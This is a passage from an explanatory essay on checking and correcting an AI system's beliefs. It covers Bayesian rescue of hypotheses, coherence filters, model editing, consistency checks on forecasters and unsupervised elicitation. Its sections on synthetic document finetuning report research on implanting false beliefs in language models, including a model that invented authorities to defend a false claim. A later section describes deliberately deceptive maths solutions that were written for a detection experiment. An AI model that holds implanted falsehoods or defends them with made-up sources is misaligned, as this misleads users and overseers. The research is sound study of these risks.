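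Someone has to supply the probabilities, and a different choice can reverse the verdict. Dorling chose figures that seemed historically plausible and argued that the conclusion about the Moon still holds under large changes to them. Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and proposes a different one. The formula above uses Strevens's assumption that the failure affects the belief only by ruling out one combination. None of this determines what the firm's starting figures should be, but the firm can at least take the helper's probability from a track record, as with the 20 notices, and write down both figures before the truck leaves.

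### How a belief can survive every failure

Suppose the website lists another closure the following week, and the truck is on time again. If the helper assumption was that the website is reliable in general, this arrival leaves the belief at 0.78, and so would a hundred more on-time arrivals. The earlier arrival already ruled out the only combination in which the truck could not be on time, and the three that remain all make an on-time arrival equally likely.

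The belief does worse if each notice is right or wrong independently of the others. A separate mistaken notice is then needed to explain each failure, and the belief falls to 0.59 after two failures, 0.37 after three and 0.19 after four. A system can avoid this decline by inventing an excuse after each failure and treating it as though it had always been certain. For example, it might decide that the website was wrong on Monday, the clock was slow on Tuesday, and the police let one truck through on Wednesday.

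Gershman argues that people's beliefs can resist evidence in this way without any wishful thinking. They only need to start with a strong belief and expect surprises to have a few definite causes, each of which would fully explain what happened. They will then always find an excuse that fits, because the evidence rules out the others. In this account, "ad hoc" just describes a claim that was improbable beforehand and would explain the result well, so there is no separate test for it.

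The firm can find out which was wrong, the belief or the helper, by checking the helper separately. If a traffic camera shows that the bridge was open, the belief goes back up to 0.9, because the truck's journey never tested it. If the camera shows an empty, closed bridge, the belief is false. Before the check, there are about 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the belief. The camera would remove 0.35 of them on average, while another on-time arrival with no camera would remove none.

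Checking isn't always possible, so it helps to have a rule for when a rescue is acceptable. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described scientific theories as having a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of helper assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists may change the belt to save the core. Lakatos counted a series of such changes as progress if it added new predictions and some of them came true.

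The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to rescue Newton's theory from a failed prediction by proposing an undiscovered planet, and he was right only the first time. In 1845 Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that an unknown planet could be pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

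Both proposals led to new predictions, so Lakatos's test could not have distinguished between them when they were first made. Applying the test takes time and careful confirmation, because people who expect to see a planet sometimes report one that isn't there. A proposal that rescues a theory without predicting anything new can be rejected sooner. For example, when an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to find the effects expected of the aether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the aether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide them. Karl Popper complained that their proposal "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

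A belief filter can apply Lakatos's test by requiring anyone who blames a helper assumption to say what else should be true if that assumption was wrong, and when somebody will check. For example, if the website was wrong, the camera will show traffic on the bridge. Until that check, the belief keeps its reduced probability of 0.78. If nobody can name a further prediction, the excuse may still be true, but the firm shouldn't raise the belief's probability because of it.

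### Rejecting evidence that doesn't fit

Sometimes the only sign of a faulty measurement is that it conflicts with everything else a system believes. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, had travelled faster than light from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to Gran Sasso in Italy. The result was statistically very strong, but most physicists suspected an error because it contradicted relativity. The cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

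The same caution can preserve a mistake. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave better values, but researchers played down results that differed from Millikan's, and the accepted figure took decades to reach the correct one. Trpin and Justin use these two cases in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* to ask when it helps to reject evidence that makes one's beliefs less coherent.

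In one simulation, agents learn about a small artificial world. In the main version, each observation records whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which of these variables affect which others, but have to estimate the probabilities. They start with estimates that differ from the true values by up to a set amount, then receive 100 observations in each of 50 rounds.

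Normal agents accept every new estimate. Coherence agents first use the new estimate to find the most probable state of the world, such as "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet", and measure how well the parts of that state fit together. If the fit is worse than before, they reject the whole batch of observations and keep their old estimate.

Trpin and Justin tried three measures of fit. Suppose a restaurant is crowded on 50% of evenings, noisy on 50%, and both on 40%.

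- Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were independent. Here that is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6.
- The Olsson–Glass measure divides the probability that all are true by the probability that at least one is. Here that is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.
- The Hartmann–Trpin measure divides that overlap by what the overlap would be if the claims were independent. Here that is 0.67 / 0.33 = 2.

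The results depended on the kind of error in the evidence, and the choice of measure made little difference. In one set of runs, the simulation flipped a share of the observed values at random, as a faulty sensor might. The table shows how much better or worse the coherence agents did than the normal ones after 50 rounds. The unit is the average log score an agent would lose by using its own probabilities instead of the true ones.

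| Values flipped at random | Starting probabilities within 0.05 of the truth | Starting probabilities off by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 better | 0.12 better |
| 15% | 0.24 better | 0.05 worse |
| 5% | 0.02 better | 0.08 worse |

Rejecting evidence helped most when the observations were very noisy and the agent already had nearly correct beliefs. Normal agents did badly there because they treated the flipped values as accurate. For example, the grass in this world is never wet without rain or a sprinkler, but flipping 30% of the values makes wet grass without either look common, and more data with the same noise doesn't correct this. When there was little noise, the coherence agents rejected good evidence and kept their early mistakes.

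In another set of runs, some observations came from a biased source, as if a sprinkler manufacturer had paid for studies that played down the effect of rain. Coherence agents almost always did worse than normal agents, by up to 0.14, and the larger losses were mostly among those that started with poor beliefs. In one example, a coherence agent moved steadily away from the truth while a normal agent in the same conditions moved towards it. Trpin and Justin suggest that the filter sometimes accepted biased observations and rejected sound ones.

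The results held over 500 rounds, with fewer observations per round, and in a larger world with eight variables. But the simulation had only these two kinds of agent, so it can't show whether measuring coherence helps or whether ignoring most of the data would do as well. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit to the agents' conservatism, which points towards the second explanation. The filter's value also depends on whether errors are random or biased, which is rarely known in advance in real systems.

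A conflict with existing beliefs is therefore a good reason to inspect a measurement, but not to delete it. Physicists checked the equipment instead of simply discarding the neutrino result, and found the problem with the cable. If the firm knows how often a sensor is wrong, it can also weight the readings accordingly. A reading from a wet-or-dry road sensor that errs 5% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 19, while one from a sensor that errs 30% of the time shifts them by a factor of only about 2.3. This weighting doesn't deal with bias, for which the firm needs a source that doesn't share the same reason to be wrong. For example, checking whether a driver reports delays honestly requires a record other than that driver's own logbook.

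### How language models weigh evidence

All these calculations need someone to judge how strongly a result counts for or against a claim. If a language model makes that judgement, its errors carry through to every later step. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured those errors with a benchmark built from published biology data.

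Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The other two subjects are the genes that cancer cells need to grow and the genetic variants linked to human traits. The model can't see the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, but it sees up to 16 results from other experiments. Some are closely related, such as the same drug's effect in other cells, and some are irrelevant. The model has to give the probability that the direct experiment supported the hypothesis.

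Half of the hypotheses are true, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring 0.277 and 0.288. Their forecasts were still informative, since they gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. Their main fault was assigning probabilities that were too low. This may be partly reasonable, because only about 9% of the drug measurements in the source data showed a significant effect, and the benchmark raised the share of true hypotheses to half. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

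Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one result at a time and recorded each change in the model's stated probability. If a model multiplies its odds by ten after seeing a result, the actual odds that the hypothesis is true should also be ten times higher, measured over many such cases. Every model tested overreacted. The worst was the open model Qwen3 when it answered without written reasoning. A tenfold change in its stated odds corresponded to a real change of only about 1.35 times. Some of this gap comes from random variation between answers, which makes the overreaction look larger than it is.

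The models also judged the relevance of evidence differently than biologists did. All of them gave too little weight to drugs that work by the same mechanism as the one in question, and Claude Opus 5 gave too much to broad summaries of a drug's effects. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranking could be wrong in places. Some models also gave more weight to evidence that came early.

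Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score of its stated probabilities, which improved the score from 0.334 to 0.193 and nearly removed the overreaction. A version that output a number directly, without stating it in words, reached 0.177. But when they trained that version on two of the subjects and tested it on the third, it had learnt how confident to be in general but not how to tell true hypotheses from false ones in the new subject. A firm can get much of the gain in calibration more cheaply by comparing a model's past probabilities with known outcomes and rescaling the new ones to match.

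Better judgement of evidence also helps in deciding what to check next. The traffic camera's 0.35 bits was the uncertainty before the check minus the expected uncertainty after it. Igoe and colleagues used a trained model to make the same calculation for each of 16 possible experiments, then chose the experiment with the highest result. The chosen experiment removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose directly. The trained model did no better than the others when asked directly, so the gain came from doing the calculation. A filter should likewise use code to work out which suspect to check first.

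### Changing a belief inside the network

Once the firm knows which belief is wrong, it has to correct that belief. Suppose the city opens a tunnel beside the bridge, so that a closure no longer stops the route. If the belief is in a written record, someone can change the entry, but if it is in the network's weights, changing the answer to one question isn't enough. The system should also stop recommending the £500 detour for the vaccine truck and stop predicting that every truck will be late during a closure. Its beliefs about rain should stay the same. Some consequences are unclear, such as whether the tunnel floods.

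Researchers call such corrections *model editing*. They usually adjust the weights until the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt, then test whether related answers have changed and unrelated ones have not. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 unsolved problems with this approach.

The right result of a model edit can be unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or something else. The correct response to new information also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editors rarely examine. An edit usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, so the model has nothing to judge it by. Working out every consequence of an edit would also take computing time that the system needs for its job.

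It is also hard to test whether an edit worked. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Most tests measure how well an editing method can turn a true answer into a false one. A belief filter has to replace false answers with true ones, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this is harder.

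The remaining problems concern whether a model has beliefs that can be edited at all. It may be imitating many different authors, in which case an edit might change only one of the characters it plays. Nothing in its training clearly teaches it to revise connected beliefs together. Its uncertainty is also hard to edit. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer 80% of the time or by always giving it and adding "I am 80% sure", and changing one behavior may not change the other.

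To measure the failure exactly, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world where, for example, people who studied at a school of architecture were likely to be architects. Because the researchers had set the rules, they could calculate how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would respond to each edit. After editing the model's belief about where someone had studied, they could check whether its probabilities for that person's occupation changed by the right amount. Edits spread poorly to related beliefs, and the model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's.

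Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Believe It or Not* with a different method, *synthetic document finetuning*. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, had a language model turn it into 40,000 varied documents such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. They compared this with telling the model the claim in its instructions and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights associated with particular facts.

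One study tested how widely each of 24 false claims affected a model's answers, how well the claim held up when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity for it resembled that for true claims. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. After training on documents, the model used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Putting a claim in the model's instructions also had wide effects, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure. AlphaEdit, a method for editing a model's weights, usually changed some of the model's statements but not what followed from them.

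Most beliefs from document training survived even when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, and they survived four rounds of argument with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking one question is therefore not enough to tell whether a correction has worked. The measured rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers left out answers that did not clearly favour either version.

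When a model is trained on documents, the person who writes the description of the world still has to work out the consequences before training starts, such as whether the tunnel floods. The training can also affect the model's judgment on unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

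Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate round of training for each belief. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special label. They then put a new fact in the label and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge, without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

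These beliefs were shallower than those from single-fact training. The model gave them up more often when a user pushed back, and it often cited the label as its source when the fact concerned events after its original training. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the label raised its scores on most tests. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learnt to leave out the source without believing the fact any more deeply. They therefore also looked at the model's internal activity, where words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less than in the original model. This supports the idea that the model was not internally treating the facts as false.

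The method would suit a belief filter because people could edit a short written list and the model would use the entries like the rest of its knowledge. But it works just as well for false entries, which makes it dangerous. In one published example, the model invented authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. If the firm listed "a closure no longer stops the route" by mistake, the system might defend the error instead of reporting that it conflicts with the road map.

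The firm should therefore test a correction on more than the sentence it changed. Before the edit, it can write down three sets of questions. The first set contains questions whose answers should change, such as whether the vaccine truck needs a detour. The second contains questions whose answers should stay the same, such as how much rain delays trucks. The third challenges the new belief with arguments and contrary reports, including good ones that ought to change the system's mind. If the tunnel later closes, the firm will want the system to be able to give up the correction.

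## Checking beliefs against one another

Even after the delivery firm has tested its beliefs one at a time, they may conflict. Suppose its system gives a probability of 0.6 to "the bridge will be open tomorrow" and also 0.6 to "the bridge will be closed tomorrow". The firm can see today that something is wrong, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. Checks like this are quick and easy because they need no outcomes, but they are of limited help in finding out which beliefs are true.

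### Why incoherence costs accuracy

The table adds up the Brier scores for both claims about the bridge, where lower is better.

| Probabilities for open and closed | Total if the bridge is open | Total if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the total whatever happens to the bridge. It also reduces the log loss, from 2.06 bits for the incoherent pair to 2 bits for the coherent one.

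The mathematician Bruno de Finetti described the same fault in terms of bets. If the system treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the bridge is open and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is closed, so it spends £1.20 and gets back £1. De Finetti proved in 1937 that someone can arrange a guaranteed profit like this exactly when the probabilities break the laws of probability. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the matching result for proper scores in general in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. They showed that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better no matter what happens, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way.

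You can see why this works for the Brier score by plotting the two probabilities as a point in a square. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line between them. The Brier total is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. If the point is off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that for other scores the better set is still the nearest coherent one, but the measure of distance depends on the score.

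The theorem guarantees that some coherent set does better, but it doesn't show which coherent set is true. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent but scores very badly if the bridge is closed. An incoherent forecaster can also beat a coherent one by knowing more. If the bridge is open, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 scores ten times better than 0.5 and 0.5.

The guarantee also covers only total accuracy, so an individual forecast can get worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by 5% is also a win by 1%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% and 45%. If the right figures are 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves total accuracy but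 makes the first forecast wrong, which doesn't help someone who needed only that forecast.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes measuring incoherence by the largest profit that a set of bets could guarantee. In the bridge example, this is 10p for every £1 of tickets. A set of answers that scores zero passes every possible coherence test. Andrews stresses that a system can pass and still hold terrible beliefs.

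### Coherence for a reasoner with limited time

To calculate that profit, a computer has to consider every combination of outcomes, and 30 yes-or-no claims can have more than a billion. Mathematics is harder, because a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to give probability 1 to every theorem, including those nobody has proved. No real system can do this, so we need a standard for reasoners with limited computing time.

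*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each claim every day. A share in a claim pays £1 if the claim is true. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves one theorem after another. Every betting strategy that a computer could carry out reasonably fast counts as a trader. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while the possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit it.

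This condition forces the prices towards coherence over time. If the prices of a claim and its denial kept adding up to 1.2, a trader could sell both every day and make 20p each time, so the sum has to approach 1. The prices also have to reflect patterns before anyone proves them. If every claim of some easily recognised kind turns out to be a theorem, a trader could profit by buying such claims early, so the reasoner has to learn to price them near 1 in advance. For a digit of pi too distant to compute, the right price for "this digit is a 7" is about 0.1, unless some fast method can predict it better.

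Garrabrant and colleagues also described a program that meets the standard. It simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices at which their combined trades make no profit. Successful traders gain money and move prices more, much as good forecasters gain weight under Hedge. But the program is far too slow to be practical, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the reasoner may stay incoherent. The standard still makes sense for a belief filter. A system should fix the conflicts it can find with the computing it has, and some temporary incoherence doesn't prove that it reasons badly.

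### Do the laws of probability apply to language models?

A language model that has only learnt to predict text might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is the bridge open?" and 0.6 after "Is the bridge closed?". These numbers are incoherent as probabilities about the bridge, but they could both be correct forecasts of what people write after each question.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that norms of coherence don't apply to models that have only learnt to predict text. They say that a false belief is defective, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it predicts the training text badly. The training text contains contradictions, so a model that contradicted itself could be predicting it well. They call such a model *arational*, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person who holds contradictory beliefs.

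They think the norms do apply once further training rewards truthfulness. The model's internal states then have the function of being true, and the accuracy argument about Brier scores applies to them as it does to people's beliefs. The states could also acquire that function through a camera that connects the model to the world, or through training text that someone chose because it was true.

One objection is that human raters reward what they believe, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how close the connection to truth has to be. They also think a model that has had both kinds of training is hard to judge, because when it contradicts itself, it may be failing at truthfulness or succeeding at imitating contradictory text. To tell which, someone would have to train a model on text with a known amount of contradiction. In the artificial world that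 Hase and colleagues built for their editing experiments, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the amount of incoherence in its training text.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's degree of belief in a claim. They ask whether the claim is true and compare the chances of the possible replies:

degree of belief = *P*(agree) / (*P*(agree) + *P*(disagree)).

For example, if a model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. The degrees of belief in a claim and its denial don't have to add up to 1, so they can be used to measure incoherence. The definition fails for a model that lies.

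If the delivery firm uses the model's numbers as forecasts about the bridge, incoherent numbers will make those forecasts less accurate, whether or not the model is at fault. The firm therefore doesn't have to settle what a model ought to do, but it does have to make sure that all the numbers are answers to the same kind of question. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions, because the answers it gives as different characters need not agree.

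### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) derived ten checks from the laws of probability. They generated sets of logically related questions, asked a model each question separately, and calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. The table shows four of the checks, with results for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial.

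| Check | What the probabilities must do | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its denial add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a claim get the same number | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A claim is no more probable than what follows from it | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
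| Conditional | *P*(A) × *P*(B if A) = *P*(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

(The failure rates are for questions from forecasting sites.)

The delivery system would pass the conditional check if it gave a probability of 0.25 to rain, 0.8 to a late truck if it rains, and 0.2 to both rain and a late truck. In the study, forecasters that did well on this check also tended to forecast well. The negation check was much less informative, and on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on it forecast slightly worse. Some of the conditional check's correlation with forecasting arises because better models are better at both tasks. But errors on a general knowledge test correlated with forecasting scores only at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, so the conditional check adds some information. The sample was small, and all the forecasters are now old.

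Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by replacing its answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made it more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. They point out that a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

Training on real outcomes doesn't remove every inconsistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced a small model's violations by 15% overall, measured by guaranteed profit, but made its violations of the negation rule 46% worse.

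Some apparent incoherence comes from how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B's average violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when researchers used the probability of its first token, but 0.122 when they asked it to state a probability. A model called Jev, which gives probabilities as its native output, scored 0.064, but even its probabilities for three outcomes that covered every possibility added up to about 1.14 rather than 1. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), where researchers read probabilities from models' internal activity, at most 0.2% of the pairs of statements met all the conditions exactly. A filter therefore has to tolerate some incoherence, because none of these systems can be expected to be perfectly coherent.

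The best evidence that fixing inconsistencies can help comes from Yuan and colleagues. They took questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and generated related ones, such as the opposite of each question, the alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered each question separately. The probabilities it gave to a claim and its denial should add up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22. A smaller model then read all the answers in a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave new probabilities. Yuan and colleagues had trained this model to score well on questions with known outcomes, to be consistent, and to stay near the original forecasts.

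| Method | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 9.3% better | 14 to 17% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | 6.6% better | 47 to 58% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | 2.8% better | None |
| Language model without the special training | 4.0% worse | None |

Neither of the two methods that removed every inconsistency was the most accurate, and one made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The inconsistency meant that at least one answer in the group was wrong, but the model needed the evidence behind the answers to identify which. This gives the delivery firm another reason to store each belief's source as well as its probability.

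### Letting coherence choose the beliefs

Some researchers go further and use coherence to decide which claims count as true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that marks unlabelled claims true or false using only a pretrained model and some simple logical rules. The researchers then train or prompt the model with these labels.

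The search tries to maximise

*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(label of one claim, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels, which is high if the model could guess each label from the others. The number *α*, which usually starts at 50, sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions. Without the second term, which penalizes contradictions, the search could mark every claim true, since that makes each label easy to guess. For example, it would be a contradiction to label two different answers to the same arithmetic problem "true".

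Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up its list gradually:

1. It picks a few claims, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, usually one with a logical link to a claim it has already labelled. It can also return to an old claim.
3. It gives the claim the label that the model finds most likely in view of the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest *U*.
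5. It keeps the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

The search accepts a change that lowers *U* by 2 about 82% of the time when *T* is 10, but only 14% of the time once *T* has fallen to 1. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start. ICM also repairs contradictions before it evaluates a new label, so one correct label can overturn several wrong ones. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

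The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on reference labels. The reference labels were the correct answers in every task except choosing the better reply, where they came from ordinary human raters.

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
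| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task tests whether ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for ICM. An older method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that is consistent between a claim and its denial. It reached only 63% on misconceptions. Mutual predictability seems to account for most of the difference.

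Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to label which poem in each pair was better. It did no better than chance. The model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so the most coherent set of labels didn't reflect their preference. ICM finds a concept that the model already has and that stands out in the examples, so the labels will be mostly true if that concept is truth.

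Wen and colleagues also made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its mistakes in random places. Models given those labels did worse than models given ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better match the model's own understanding of the task. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use ICM as a belief filter, because if they are right, ICM's mistakes would also match that understanding, and the model would have trouble noticing them.

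### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a list of answers as

log₂ *P*(answer 1) + log₂ *P*(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ *P*(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole list. Without its minus sign, it is also the number of bits needed to store the list using the model's predictions, so the most coherent answers are the most compressible. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

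In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest have mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on chips, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Someone who guesses each answer separately will say mustard for burgers and ketchup for chips, because each has a 35% share, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. But that pair has a probability of 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits to store. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 and takes 1.74 bits, so it is the more coherent pair.

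Compressible answers are less likely to fit a set of correct examples by luck. Suppose somebody checks *N* randomly chosen answers from a list that takes *L* bits to store. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − *δ*, the accuracy on the checked answers differs from the accuracy on the whole list by at most

√((2*L* + log₂ e + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*).

For 1,000 checked answers and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points if the list takes 100 bits and 11 points if it takes 10. Coherence makes a limited number of tests more useful, but it doesn't replace them, because the formula gives no guarantee without checked answers.

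ICM uses no checked answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model already contains the necessary supervision because it has learnt from so much text. They offer only a conjecture, with a rough argument, about when maximising coherence alone gives the same result as also fitting known answers. They prove that a pretrained model is the best available codebook, but only for a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases, so other methods may do better in typical ones. The theory also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect the probability of the list, which is only roughly true of language models.

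For a belief filter, the most important assumption Qiu and colleagues make is that the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generates correct answers. To the objection that their method would settle on a coherent conspiracy theory, they reply that most such theories conflict with what the model learnt from its training text. They leave open whether this is enough to identify the best set of beliefs. Their reply is convincing for fringe theories but much weaker for popular mistakes, which may well be easier to compress than the truth.

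In one of their experiments on coherence, a small language model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%. That round usually came about halfway through, so further revision tended to undo some of the gain. Identifying the best round required knowing the correct answers.

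In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately deceptive ones. A very small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probability more than deceptive ones did, which let the small model tell the two kinds apart. Qiu and colleagues caution that lies written on request may be easier to catch than other lies.

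### When something other than truth fits better

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. On those benchmarks, truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half of the claims are true, and every question has an answer. They built tests without these advantages. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate, in which a model labels some examples, reads its own labels, and labels the examples again. They also tested several kinds of probe that read a model's internal activity.

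Researchers first added distractions to pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers then tested whether the methods could identify which political statements fact-checkers had rated as correct. Every method except one kind of pooled probe produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. A belief filter that used such methods could therefore appear to select true claims when it was actually selecting by political leaning.

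Methods did poorly with unbalanced training examples in a test of ranking malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones. The score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so guessing gets 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learnt from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained on a different and very easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller. That probe had the correct answers for its easy task, so a few beliefs that are already certain may be a better guide than many untested ones. Imbalance didn't always lower scores, since some probes on maths problems did as well or better when every training example was wrong, though they did much worse when every one was right.

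The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%. No unsupervised method reached 60%, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Combining several probes, or adding easy examples with known answers, helped only in some cases.

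These failures are hard to notice. People use such methods because they have no correct answers to check the labels against, so they could not tell that the labels tracked politics.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

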